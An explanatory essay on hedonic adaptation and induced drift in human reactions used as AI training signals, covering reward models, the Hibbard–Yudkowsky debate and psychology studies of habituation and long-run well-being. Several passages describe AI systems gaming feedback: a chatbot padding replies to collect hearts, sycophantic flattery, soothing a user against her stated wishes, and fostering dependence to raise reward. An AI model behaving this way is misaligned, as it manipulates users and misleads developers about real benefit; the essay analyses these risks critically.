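# Hedonic adaptation and induced drift in human feelings used as a training signal

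## What it means to train a machine on people's feelings

Some AI systems learn partly from how people feel about the systems' behavior. Chatbot developers collect heart and thumb reactions, video services ask viewers for ratings, and researchers have analyzed the facial expressions of people watching a machine at work. Feelings are an unstable training signal because they fade as an experience repeats and shift with what a person has come to expect. The system also acts on the same people it learns from, often daily, so it can alter the reactions that train it.

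### A closing line, week by week

In a hypothetical chat assistant, users can tap a heart on any reply. In the first week, a few replies happen to end with a warm line such as "Take care, I'm rooting for you." Users heart 30 of every 10,000 replies with the line, compared with 10 of every 10,000 without it. These figures are invented but plausible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot hearted about one message in a thousand, and that farewells were among the favourites.

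A heart is a *reaction signal*, any measured sign of how a person feels about a system's output that is used to train or select the system. Users cannot judge every draft the assistant might write, so in the second week engineers train a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from past hearts to predict the feedback a new reply would get. Its prediction becomes the *reward*, the number a learning system is trained to maximize. Training then adjusts the assistant's *policy*, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Since the warm line predicts hearts, the new policy adds it to nearly every reply, including those about the soup recipe, the tax question, and the bad news about the car.

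By week six, users have read the line hundreds of times, and replies with it now get 10 hearts per 10,000. The developer still sends one reply in fifty without the line for comparison, and the rate for those has also fallen, from 10 to about 3, because an answer that simply stops has begun to feel curt. When the engineers retrain on the new data, replies with the line still get about three times as many hearts as replies without it, so the policy keeps the line and perhaps drifts towards something warmer. Users are sending no more hearts than they did before the line existed, but removing it now would reduce the number by about two-thirds.

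Training a system on people's feelings creates a loop. The system acts, people react, the developer retrains it on their reactions, and people whom the old version has already affected then use the new one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training part of this loop for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, then updates the model to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

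### The reactions in use

Developers and researchers have tried at least five kinds of signal.

- Faces. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used viewers' facial reactions to improve a model that draws sketches. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) mapped facial features directly to reward values. The attraction is that nobody has to press a button.
- Voices. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertised a voice interface that learns from users' reactions by optimising for their happiness and satisfaction. This is sales copy, with no account of the method.
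- Emoji and thumbs. Besides Meta's hearts there is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, which OpenAI added as a reward signal in April 2025.
- Self-report. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asks some viewers, on a scale of 1 to 5, how far a video matches their interests. YouTube asks for one to five stars.
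- Scores from simulated users. In *RLVER* (2025) a program plays the user and outputs an emotion score from 0 to 100, which serves as the reward.

Most viewers never see a survey and most pleased users never tap a heart, so Meta and YouTube both train models to predict how the people they did not ask would answer. Much of what these systems learn from is therefore predicted feelings, based on the feelings of other people or the same people's earlier feelings.

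### The feeling, the report and the good

A heart on a reply is a user's report, usually prompted by a feeling such as relief or amusement. Whether the reply helped the user is a separate question. Wrong tax advice with a kind ending can please the user and earn a heart, but also lead to a fine.

Reports don't reliably track feelings. People tap from habit or politeness, or to say goodbye, and many people who enjoy a reply don't tap at all. Meta measured one such gap when it checked its older rules of thumb for guessing viewers' interests against the survey. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules made between videos and their interests. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, which is a clear gain, but the survey is itself a report. *Echo-N1* (2025), which concerns training for empathetic conversation, identifies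 a problem with self-report itself, which is that what people say they prefer can differ from what they need at that moment. A reward model trained only on stated preferences will keep giving high scores to the wrong replies.

The gap between feeling and benefit is harder to close with better measurement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than holding her to the diet. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. Even a perfect measurement of her feelings would not reveal the problem. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2025. Users in a small test liked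 an update to ChatGPT, but the company withdrew it within days of release because it flattered people and fed their anger.

*Reward hacking* is the usual name for raising the measured reward without improving what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a system may collect hearts without pleasing anyone, or please people without helping them.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

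The idea of hard-wiring human happiness into a machine as its reward is at least 25 years old. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought fixed laws of robotics would always leave loopholes, and he proposed an alternative in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into much more capable machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw some of the danger, warning that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that killed unhappy people.

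Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, answered on a mailing list in May 2003 that two easily produced things would satisfy such a machine: a drug he called "euphoride", which gives people the feeling of happiness without a good life, and vast numbers of tiny mannequins, which show the outward signs of happiness but feel nothing. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this described a crude stimulus-response device. He said a truly intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness meant family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's response to warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

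Yudkowsky (2008) replaced the mannequins with smiling faces in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), responding to the draft in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought it was contradictory for a machine to be intelligent enough to run the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a person. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, argued that intelligence does not help here, because the machine is its code and does not review that code and reject it if it misses the point. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular faces, so nobody has the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, it is too late to correct it.

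In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky later restated this as a point about learning from examples. A training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fits two concepts of "smile" equally well, one that excludes tiny molecular faces and one that includes them. Even a machine that learned exactly which human expressions count could fix people's faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard was right that recognition improves with ability, and a capable system today would not mistake a smiley for a person. Yudkowsky's stronger argument still holds, because it concerns what the machine is rewarded for, regardless of what it can recognise. Neither had experimental evidence. Six years later, Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, dismissed the smiley-faces as moot but conceded a different mistake: the machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that they were easier to satisfy.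 This part of the exchange comes closest to present systems, because it requires no molecular engineering, only regular contact with people whose tastes can change.

### Three sources of change

People's reactions would shift to some extent even without AI. A user might tire of tapping hearts, or start a harder job and have less patience. This is *natural drift*. *Induced drift* is change that the system's own behaviour causes. The two can be hard to separate, so it helps to ask what caused a given change.

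Some of the drift in people's feelings is the fading that any repetition causes. A phrase loses its effect with repetition whether it comes from a greeting card or a chatbot, and this would happen even if the chatbot learned nothing. The fading counts as natural drift if people would have encountered the repetition anyway, and as induced drift if the system controls how often they encounter it.

Some of the drift in people's feelings is a side effect. The imaginary assistant certainly caused its users to hear plain answers as curt, but training favored the warm line because of the hearts users immediately gave it, and did not reward it for lowering their opinion of everything else.

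The remaining source is change that the system is rewarded for causing. An *influence incentive* exists where changing a person's reactions earns more reward than leaving them unchanged. Suppose the assistant sometimes asks users whether they are lonely. The question puts people off at first, so the assistant gets fewer hearts, but those who stay start to lean on it, and by week eight they heart almost everything. Whether training favours the question depends on the *horizon*, which is how many future steps of reward the system takes into account. A system with a horizon of one step is *myopic*, and only the early loss counts. If training adds up reward over all eight weeks, making people dependent earns more reward, and the system can learn to do it through ordinary trial and error, without any plan to manipulate anyone. Alice's assistant learned to soothe her in the same way.

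All of these can produce similar curves in a log of hearts, but they need different remedies. Rotating the closing lines would slow the fading but leave the incentive to build dependence. A shorter horizon would remove that incentive, though people would still tire of a repeated line. Carroll and colleagues consider shortening the horizon useful but imperfect, since it can create other incentives to influence people.

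### Why training assumes a signal that holds still

A signal is *stationary* if the same output keeps drawing the same average response, and *nonstationary* if that response changes over time. Reinforcement learning, the standard method of training by reward, normally looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action the system takes, H is the horizon, and R is the function that assigns a reward to each step. R does not depend on the date or on the state of mind of the person reacting, so the same reply in the same situation gets the same reward in week one and in week six. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods for fitting AI to human preferences also assume a single, static reward function.

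Engineers have practical reasons to assume that people's reactions keep the same meaning over time. Reactions are scarce, so engineers pool them over long periods, which makes sense only if a heart given in March means the same as one given in June. A reward model also has to stay fixed for a while so that a policy can train against it. The assumption often does little harm. For example, people go on valuing correct sums however many they have been given. It does more harm when the value of the output lies in how it feels, because a reward model built in week one will still predict 30 hearts for a line that now earns 10. Yudkowsky gives the statistical reason, which is that past accuracy guarantees nothing once new cases stop coming from the same process as the training data.

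In 2004, Hibbard's *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* suggested that the part of a machine that recognises happiness should never stop learning, guided by people's agreement, because the world would keep changing and intelligent machines would cause much of the change. Such retraining keeps the measure of happiness up to date, but it also lets the machine's effects on people change the measure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the company withdrew an update to the model in 2025, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

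### Words for feelings that fade

Psychology has several terms for what happened to the closing line, each with a different meaning. *Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Hedonic adaptation*, a broader term, is the fading of the pleasure or displeasure that a lasting or repeated change brings, as when people stop enjoying a pay rise. The *hedonic treadmill*, which the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell named in 1971, is the much stronger hypothesis that adaptation returns people to about the same level of happiness whatever happens to them. This hypothesis could be false even though jokes go stale.

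A person's *baseline* is the level of experience they have come to expect, and new experience feels good or bad relative to it. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) applies a similar idea to artificial learners. It defines happiness as the value of what the learner got minus the value it expected, so a treat that is fully expected adds no happiness.

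Whether training keeps reinforcing the imaginary assistant's warm line depends on whether users have habituated to it or their baseline has risen. If users had only habituated, the line's hearts would have dropped from 30 to 10 while plain replies stayed at 10. The line would have had no advantage, and the next round of training would have stopped reinforcing it. When the baseline rises, plain replies get fewer hearts too. The warm line still scores higher, so each round of retraining reinforces it even though it no longer makes anyone happier than they were before.

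*Liking* is the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting* is the drive to seek it again. They usually rise and fall together, but a person may open the assistant more often each week while enjoying it less. A developer who counted only visits would see success and miss the decline that a count of hearts would show.

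## How feelings fade with repetition: experiments and long-run surveys

Since the 1880s, psychologists have described responses that fade with repetition, first in reflexes and later in people's enjoyment of food, music and possessions. Their experiments usually last minutes or days. Separate surveys follow people for years after a wedding, a dismissal or a disabling illness. Writers often use "adaptation" for both kinds of finding, which causes confusion because liking for a song can drop within a minute, while a lottery prize can still raise life satisfaction more than ten years later.

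### The properties of habituation

Richard Thompson and William Spencer drew up the standard list of habituation's properties in 1966, based largely on animal reflexes. In *Habituation Revisited*, Rankin, Abrams and colleagues (2008) kept most of the list and added a tenth property. Their definition of habituation, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, excludes any weakening of a response caused by tired senses or muscles.

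Four of the properties matter most for the chat assistant's closing line.

- The response falls as the stimulus repeats, until it levels off.
- It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while.
- The fall is partly specific to the stimulus, so a user who no longer notices "I'm rooting for you" may still respond to a joke.
- A new stimulus of some other sort can revive the response to the old one. Researchers call this dishabituation, and it works less well each time.

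Responses also fade faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak. A response that has faded and recovered several times fades faster the next time. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, add that habituation can be specific to the place where it happened, which would mean that a phrase that has lost its effect in one app might still work in another.

Most of this evidence concerns reflexes, in which the stimulus comes before the response. A reward comes after the behaviour and is supposed to strengthen it, so reinforcement theory predicts that repetition will increase responding, while habituation theory predicts that it will reduce it. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that rewards also lose their effect with repetition, and that weak sensory rewards do so much faster than food or water. When they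 rewarded animals only by turning on a light, the animals responded less if the light came on more often. They count smiles and praise among these weak rewards. They cite a review of experiments in which praise improved people's performance on a task less if the experimenter had already praised them beforehand. Those experiments can't settle whether people had become used to the praise or had received enough approval for the day. If Lloyd and colleagues are right, a kind sentence at the end of every reply should lose its effect quickly, since it is both weak and frequent.

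### A lunch experiment and its successors

*Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls et al., 1981) found that eating a food until satisfied made its taste less pleasant, and affected the taste of other foods much less. In the experiment, 32 students tasted eight foods, including chicken, chocolate and tinned potatoes, and rated each taste from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student then ate one randomly assigned food until satisfied, and rated all eight again 2 and 20 minutes after finishing. At 2 minutes, the eaten food's rating had fallen by 0.97 points on average, and the other foods' ratings by 0.27. At 20 minutes the drops were 0.83 and 0.26, so little of the pleasure had returned. Only four students ate each food, and roast beef was an exception, as it stayed pleasant to the students who had eaten it.

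A second experiment tested whether the ratings predicted behaviour. Twenty-four students ate either sausages or cheese on crackers, rated eight foods again, and then got an unexpected second course. Liking for the eaten food had fallen by 1.06 points, while liking for the rest was essentially unchanged (+0.01). Students who got a different food ate 2,937 kilojoules of it, while those who got the same food again ate 1,394. The more a student's liking for a food had dropped, the less of it that student ate (rank correlation 0.68). Eating sausages also lowered liking for chicken, but not for biscuits or raisins, so the fading spreads to similar things. A developer who reworded the assistant's farewell but kept the sentiment might therefore gain less than hoped.

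Liking and wanting also fell together in *An analysis of sensory-specific satiation*, in which 70 people ate either a cream cheese bagel or a chocolate chip brioche for breakfast. The pleasantness of the taste and the desire to eat more both fell further for the food they had eaten than for food they had not eaten.

Food is an awkward guide to chatbots because stomachs fill up. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, therefore gathered experiments closer to what people meet online, all with happiness ratings on a 100-point scale:

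- Students picked a sticker and put it on an everyday object. Three days later they were 4.5 points less happy with it.
- People looked at a painting three times for 15 seconds each and lost about 12 points.
- Listeners lost 15 points between ten seconds into a song and one minute in.
- Ratings of pictures from an image search fell by between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six viewings of ten seconds.

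The original experimenters mostly wanted to know what makes feelings fade faster or slower, and the sizes of the drops were by-products. The sticker study, Chugani and Irwin's *All Eyes on You* (2020), grew out of work on other people's opinions. Sunaina Chugani's dissertation, *Social forces and hedonic adaptation*, reports that people tire of a possession more slowly when they think onlookers admire it, and faster when they think onlookers dislike it. The paintings come from Chugani, Irwin and Redden's *Happily Ever After* (2015), which found in three studies that people tire more slowly of things that fit an identity they have in mind at the time. The song comes from Nelson and Meyvis's *Interrupted Consumption* (2008), which studied the effect of breaks. People enjoyed a looped fragment of music or a session in a massage chair more with interruptions, although they said beforehand that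 they would rather have none.

In Curmei and colleagues' account of the picture study, the labels for high and low sentimental value are most likely swapped. They report the larger drop for pictures with high sentimental value, but Yang and Galak, who ran the study in 2015, concluded the reverse. *Sentimental value*, Warrington College of Business' summary of their seven studies, says objects with sentimental value are less prone to hedonic adaptation.

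These experiments show that people's stated enjoyment of ordinary media can fall by a tenth of the scale or more within about a minute. The drops don't transfer directly to a product, because most of the exposures lasted seconds, the experimenter chose the timing, and participants who rate the same painting three times in a row may guess what the experimenter expects.

### Why the speed varies

In *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) use "hedonic decline" to mean the usual drop in enjoyment with repeated exposure. They group its causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and self-reflection, meaning what people think about their past consumption.

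Bodily feedback explains less of the decline in liking than most people assume, even for food. Redden (2015) notes in *Desire over Time* that liking for a food drops within a couple of minutes, well before digestion could provide any feedback. A new food can also immediately restore salivation in someone who feels full.

How quickly people tire of something depends on how they perceive it, because they tire of whichever aspect they are attending to. In one of Redden's experiments, everyone ate the same assortment of jellybeans, but some saw labels naming the flavour and others saw the word "jellybean". Those who saw the flavour labels tired more slowly, apparently because each bean seemed less like the last.

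People apparently tire of something partly because they reflect on how much of it they have had. People with severe amnesia will eat a second lunch soon after finishing the first, and imagining eating something can make people less keen on it. Redden and Galak showed people a photograph of a beach for five minutes, then asked how often they had seen it, on a scale whose range made their answer look either high or low. People whose answer looked high enjoyed the photograph less the next time, though they had seen it no more than the others. A user who notices that the assistant always says it is rooting for them may tire of the line faster than one who doesn't notice.

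Recovery is less dependable than the list of habituation's properties suggests. Si, Hu and Dai (2025), in *Lack of Autonomy and Spontaneous Recovery from Hedonic Decline*, say preferences typically return to where they were before consumption, but Redden describes two experiments with very different recovery times. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no fading, so seven days was enough for them to recover. People who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had recovered little even three weeks later. Rolls and de Waal (1985), in *Long-term sensory-specific satiety*, studied a much longer period of monotony. Refugees in an Ethiopian camp rated foods they had been eating for about six months as less pleasant than foods they had not been eating.

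People also differ in how their enjoyment changes with repetition. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) separates those whose enjoyment stays flat, those who decline steadily, and those who drop early. A person's pattern for one stimulus helps predict their pattern for another, and their pattern at a later date. An average curve may therefore describe almost no one. If half of an assistant's users never tire of the closing line and the other half tire of it within days, a reward model trained on their pooled heart reactions will favor the same middling compromise for both groups.

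Asking people in advance would not help much either. In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants, who went through a museum exhibit, film or game once. Some then predicted how a repeat would feel, while others repeated it. The predictors expected less enjoyment than the repeaters reported. Redden also cites the opposite error, in which people underestimate how fast they will tire of a product they have just bought.

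### When repetition makes people like something more

Robert Zajonc, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, found in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) that repetition can raise liking. He showed people nonsense words, made-up Chinese characters and photographs of strangers' faces up to 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more they liked it or the more positive the meaning they guessed for it. Psychologists have repeated the result many times, and Curmei and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of about 200 experiments from the two decades that followed.

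The effect also occurs with products. Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment by Hekkert and colleagues in which people saw pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in various proportions. Each additional viewing raised a shape's attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points.

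Mere exposure and hedonic decline seem to conflict mostly because they start from different levels of familiarity and liking. Zajonc's characters meant nothing to the people who saw them, and a few brief encounters made them familiar. A favourite song is already familiar and liked, so repetition can do little except reduce the liking. Spacing and attention also matter. Brief exposures spread over time favour liking, while long or rapid exposure to the same thing favours boredom. *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) pooled the experimental curves and found that liking tends to rise with the number of exposures and then fall. People can fail to predict either the rise or the fall. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell that Redden describes, people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less by the end,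 but liked it more.

Users' reactions to a new chatbot's manner of speaking probably change in both ways. In the first days, users may warm to a voice that struck them as odd, and later they may tire of its habits. A developer who measured reactions only in the first days would see them improve, and might reasonably but wrongly expect the improvement to continue.

### The lottery winners and the accident victims

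In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, the best-known study of long-run adaptation. They interviewed 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois state lottery, 22 controls from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents, 11 paraplegic and 18 quadriplegic. The winners had won within the past year and a half, and the accidents had happened within the past year. Everyone rated from 0 to 5 how happy they were now, how happy they had been before the event (for the controls, six months earlier) and how happy they expected to be in a couple of years. They also rated how pleasant they found ordinary activities such as talking with a friend, watching television or eating breakfast.

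| Group | Number | Past | Present | Expected | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 22 | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

In Brickman and colleagues' table, the accident victims were 0.86 points less happy than the controls, a statistically reliable gap of about a sixth of the scale. But the study is usually retold as showing that neither the money nor the paralysis made any lasting difference. Curmei and colleagues repeat this version, writing that major life events had a negligible effect. It seems to come from Brickman and colleagues' remark that the victims' average was still above the midpoint and that they were not as unhappy as one might expect.

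The lottery finding is closer to the popular retelling than the accident finding is, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The winners were 0.18 points happier than the controls, a difference indistinguishable from chance in groups of 22, and groups that small would also have missed a moderate real benefit. Nobody measured the winners' happiness before they won, so the "past" ratings come from memory. The accident victims' past rating of 4.41 looks a lot like nostalgia for life before the accident.

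The last column shows that winners enjoyed breakfast and chatting with friends less than the controls did. Brickman and colleagues put this down to contrast, with small pleasures feeling weaker after the thrill of winning. If so, the winners' baseline had risen, as it did for the imaginary assistant's users when plain replies began to feel curt. Quoidbach, Dunn and colleagues (2010) found something similar in *Money Giveth, Money Taketh Away*, where people who saw a picture of money before being given chocolate ate it faster and with less visible enjoyment. But experiments that use reminders of money have often failed to replicate, so this kind of contrast is plausible but still has little support.

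### What happens to people over years

Brickman's earlier hypothesis of a hedonic treadmill survived the 1978 study mostly because of its reputation. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, call the level to which people supposedly return a "set point", which the classical theories assume is mainly inherited. Replication Index (2026) objects that a theory of full adaptation cannot explain people who stay happy, such as couples who have enjoyed fifty years together.

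Panel studies test the claim properly because they interview the same people year after year, and so record each person's level before an event. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003), by the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues, uses 15 years of data from a German panel of more than 24,000 people who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. On average, people who married became slightly more satisfied around the wedding and returned to their earlier level within a couple of years. Among those whose husband or wife died, average satisfaction fell by much more than it rose among those who married, and took about eight years to come close to its earlier level.

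Individuals differed widely from the average. People who had reacted strongly to marriage, in either direction, were often still far from their starting point years later, and many moved the opposite way from what adaptation theory predicts. An average can stay flat because everyone returned to where they began, or because some people stayed happier while others ended up less happy, and Lucas and colleagues found a good deal of the latter.

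After unemployment, even average satisfaction recovered only partly. Lucas and colleagues (2004) found in the same panel that it fell sharply when people lost their jobs and remained below its old level even after they found work again. Lucas (2007) found almost no recovery after the onset of a long-term disability. He followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and after onset, and 272 people in a British panel for somewhat shorter periods. Their satisfaction dropped by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, which is moderate to large by the usual conventions. This finding differs most from the popular account of the accident victims, and it is based on far more people and on measurements from before the event.

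Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined 188 publications with 65,911 participants in *Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events*, covering eight events, among them marriage, childbirth, bereavement, unemployment and retirement. Well-being followed a different course after each event, and whether people generally consider an event desirable did not predict that course well. The researchers also separated affective well-being (how people feel from moment to moment) from cognitive well-being (how they judge their lives when asked). The events generally had stronger and more consistent effects on cognitive well-being. A smile or a heart is probably closer to momentary feeling and a survey answer closer to judgment, so a developer who uses both should not expect them to change at the same rate.

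Lotteries give the cleanest test because chance decides who gets the money among people with comparable tickets. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw, using a preregistered analysis. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players who had won less or nothing, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking with time. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were considerably smaller. This is much better evidence than Brickman's study of 22 winners. It also suggests that his result seemed convincing because he asked about happiness, which money affects less than it affects life satisfaction.

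Set points can drift even without a dramatic event. Fujita and Diener (2005) followed 3,608 Germans for 17 years, and about a quarter of them were significantly more or less satisfied in the last five years than in the first five. Most people do stay in a fairly narrow range, as the treadmill hypothesis predicts, but the evidence doesn't support its claim that everyone returns to their set point after any event.

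Unlike a repeated sentence, a marriage brings new events each week, some of them bad, so long-run surveys are a poor guide to how quickly a chatbot's appeal fades. They do rule out the convenient assumption that every effect a system has on people's feelings will fade on its own within a few years.

### Whether the feeling changed or the use of the scale

All this evidence consists of people's ratings, and a rating can fall because the feeling has faded or because the person has begun to use the scale differently. Psychologists call the second change rescaling or scale norming. Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10, then wins a fortune and discovers pleasures she had never imagined. The top of her scale now stands for something better, so she rates the same contentment only 7. After a disaster, the bottom of the scale stands for something worse, so people rate the same misery higher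 than before.

Rescaling of this sort looks like adaptation because it pulls good scores down and bad scores up. The apparent return to normal after a wedding could therefore be partly an illusion. Rescaling can't explain the lasting drop after disability or the lasting gain after a lottery win, because it would have made both look smaller. If anything, the true effects are larger than the surveys show.

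Economists have recently tried to measure the problem by asking people to rate their present and past lives at the same time, and so presumably on the same scale. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2022), Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik compared such recollections with earlier ratings in British, German and French surveys covering more than 50,000 people. On average, people remembered being less happy than they had reported at the time. Prati and Senik treated this as a memory error, because happy people exaggerated how much their lives had improved and unhappy people exaggerated how much theirs had got worse.

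In their later paper, *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), they treat such gaps as evidence of rescaling. After they correct for it, Americans' well-being rises substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, although the uncorrected ratings are famously flat over that period. They apply the same idea to the puzzling finding that Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction during the war as before it. The correction depends on accurate memories, however. If people misremember the past in the ways the 2022 paper describes, some of the supposed rescaling is just bad recall, and nobody has yet found a clean way to separate the two. It would therefore be rash to conclude either that adaptation is mostly rescaling or that rescaling is negligible.

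Researchers can check satisfaction ratings against later behaviour, which does not depend on memory. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, followed people in several countries and found that the less satisfied they were with a job, home or partner, the more likely they were to leave. The relationship was roughly linear across the scale. The ratings are therefore informative, even if the scale also stretches somewhat over the years.

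The evidence that feelings themselves fade, and not just how people use the rating scale, is stronger for short experiments. The Oxford students rated eight foods on the same sheet at the same time. If they had started using the scale more harshly after lunch, all eight ratings should have dropped, but in the second experiment only the rating of the food they had eaten fell noticeably (along with that of chicken, after sausages). When the second course was the same food again, they ate about half as much as others ate of something new. The studies of stickers and paintings had no equivalent of the second course, so the question is a little more open for them.

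Each user has some threshold for tapping a heart, and that threshold can move, even though a heart has no rating scale for users to reinterpret. Users may therefore tap fewer hearts because they feel less or because their threshold has risen. A reward model's predictions go out of date either way, but the cause matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether users are getting less out of the replies.

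### From minutes to years

| What people experienced | Time | What happened to the rating |
|---|---|---|
| A song | 50 seconds | Fell by 15 points of 100 |
| One food for lunch | 2 to 20 minutes after eating | Fell by about a quarter of the scale's range, with little recovery |
| A sticker | 3 days | Fell by 4.5 points of 100 |
| A favourite chorus, 20 times | 3 weeks of rest | Little recovery |
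| The same camp food | About 6 months | Lower than for new food |
| Marriage | About 2 years | Back to the earlier level on average |
| Death of a husband or wife | About 8 years | Close to the earlier level on average |
| Long-term disability | About 7 years | Little recovery |
| A large lottery prize | 5 to 22 years | Life satisfaction still higher |

No single rate of fading fits the results in this table, so what a reaction means depends partly on when a developer collects it. Users who send a heart usually do so within seconds of the reply. A new user's heart reflects something close to a first impression, while a daily user's reflects the feeling that remains after hundreds of earlier replies. Paid raters who compare two drafts are nearly always in the new user's position, because they see each turn of phrase only a handful of times. They could rate two closing lines equally even if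 users would feel very differently about them after two months, just as feelings about a sentimental picture and an ordinary one diverge with repeated viewing.

The spacing between exposures also matters. In the macaroni experiment, which Epstein, Carr and colleagues published in 2011, a second group ate the dish every day and did eat less of it over time. Similarly, a person who opens the assistant once a week may never tire of a line that a daily user tires of within days. If the developer pools their hearts, daily users will count for more because they see more replies, and a change in how often people visit will look like a change in how much they like what they read. Comparing users who have seen a line about equally often, at similar intervals, removes much of this confusion.

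Waiting some days before sending a survey also lets part of the short-term boredom wear off, and the answers draw more on judgment than on momentary feeling. That suits a developer who wants to know whether the assistant is useful, but only a reaction recorded on the spot can capture a user's irritation at getting the same farewell for the fortieth time in one afternoon.

The uneaten foods in Rolls and colleagues' study served as a comparison, like the plain replies that the imaginary developer kept sending. If those plain replies get fewer hearts, the baseline may have risen, or users may only have become less inclined to tap. To tell which, the developer would need another measure, such as whether people still come back to finish what they started.

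## Mathematical models of feelings that adapt

Suppose a system is rewarded for every good feeling it produces, and each good feeling raises the standard for the next one. Simple arithmetic shows how much good feeling the system can produce, and how far its log of reactions can differ from what people felt.

### A baseline that follows the stimulus

Let x be the strength of a stimulus, such as the warmth of a reply, and b the user's baseline. The feeling f is the gap between them, and after each step the baseline closes a fraction α of that gap:

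f = x − b

next b = b + αf

The numbers below are an illustration, with b starting at 0 and α = 0.5. They are not estimates for real chatbot users.

| Step | Baseline b | Feeling if x stays at 10 | x needed to keep the feeling at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 25 |

The baselines shown are for constant x. A constant stimulus loses half its effect at each step. To keep the feeling at 10, the system must add 5 units of warmth at every step, because the baseline rises by αf. With slower adaptation, such as α = 0.1, the system would still have to add warmth indefinitely, but only 1 unit per step.

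Baucells and Sarin (2007) apply a fuller version of this model to income in *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?*. They imagine Mr. Yoshi, a young professional in 1950s Japan who lives with his parents and rides a used motorcycle, and Ms. Yuki, who earns five times as much in the 1990s and travels abroad. Each is used to what they have, so they are equally happy. If income rises by one unit a year from his level to hers, predicted happiness stays constant.

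People also tend to forecast their future feelings from today's baseline, an error economists call projection bias. If nobody retrains a reward model, its predictions have the same error in full, because they still assume the baseline people had when the training data was collected.

### A bounded supply of good feeling

The second equation rearranges to f = (next b − b)/α. When the feelings from many steps are added up, every intermediate baseline appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

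total feeling = (final b − initial b)/α

Each new baseline is a weighted average of the old baseline and the stimulus x. If x never exceeds 10, a baseline that starts at 0 never exceeds 10 either, so the total is at most 10/0.5 = 20, however long the system runs. Over a thousand steps, the average is at most 0.02 per step.

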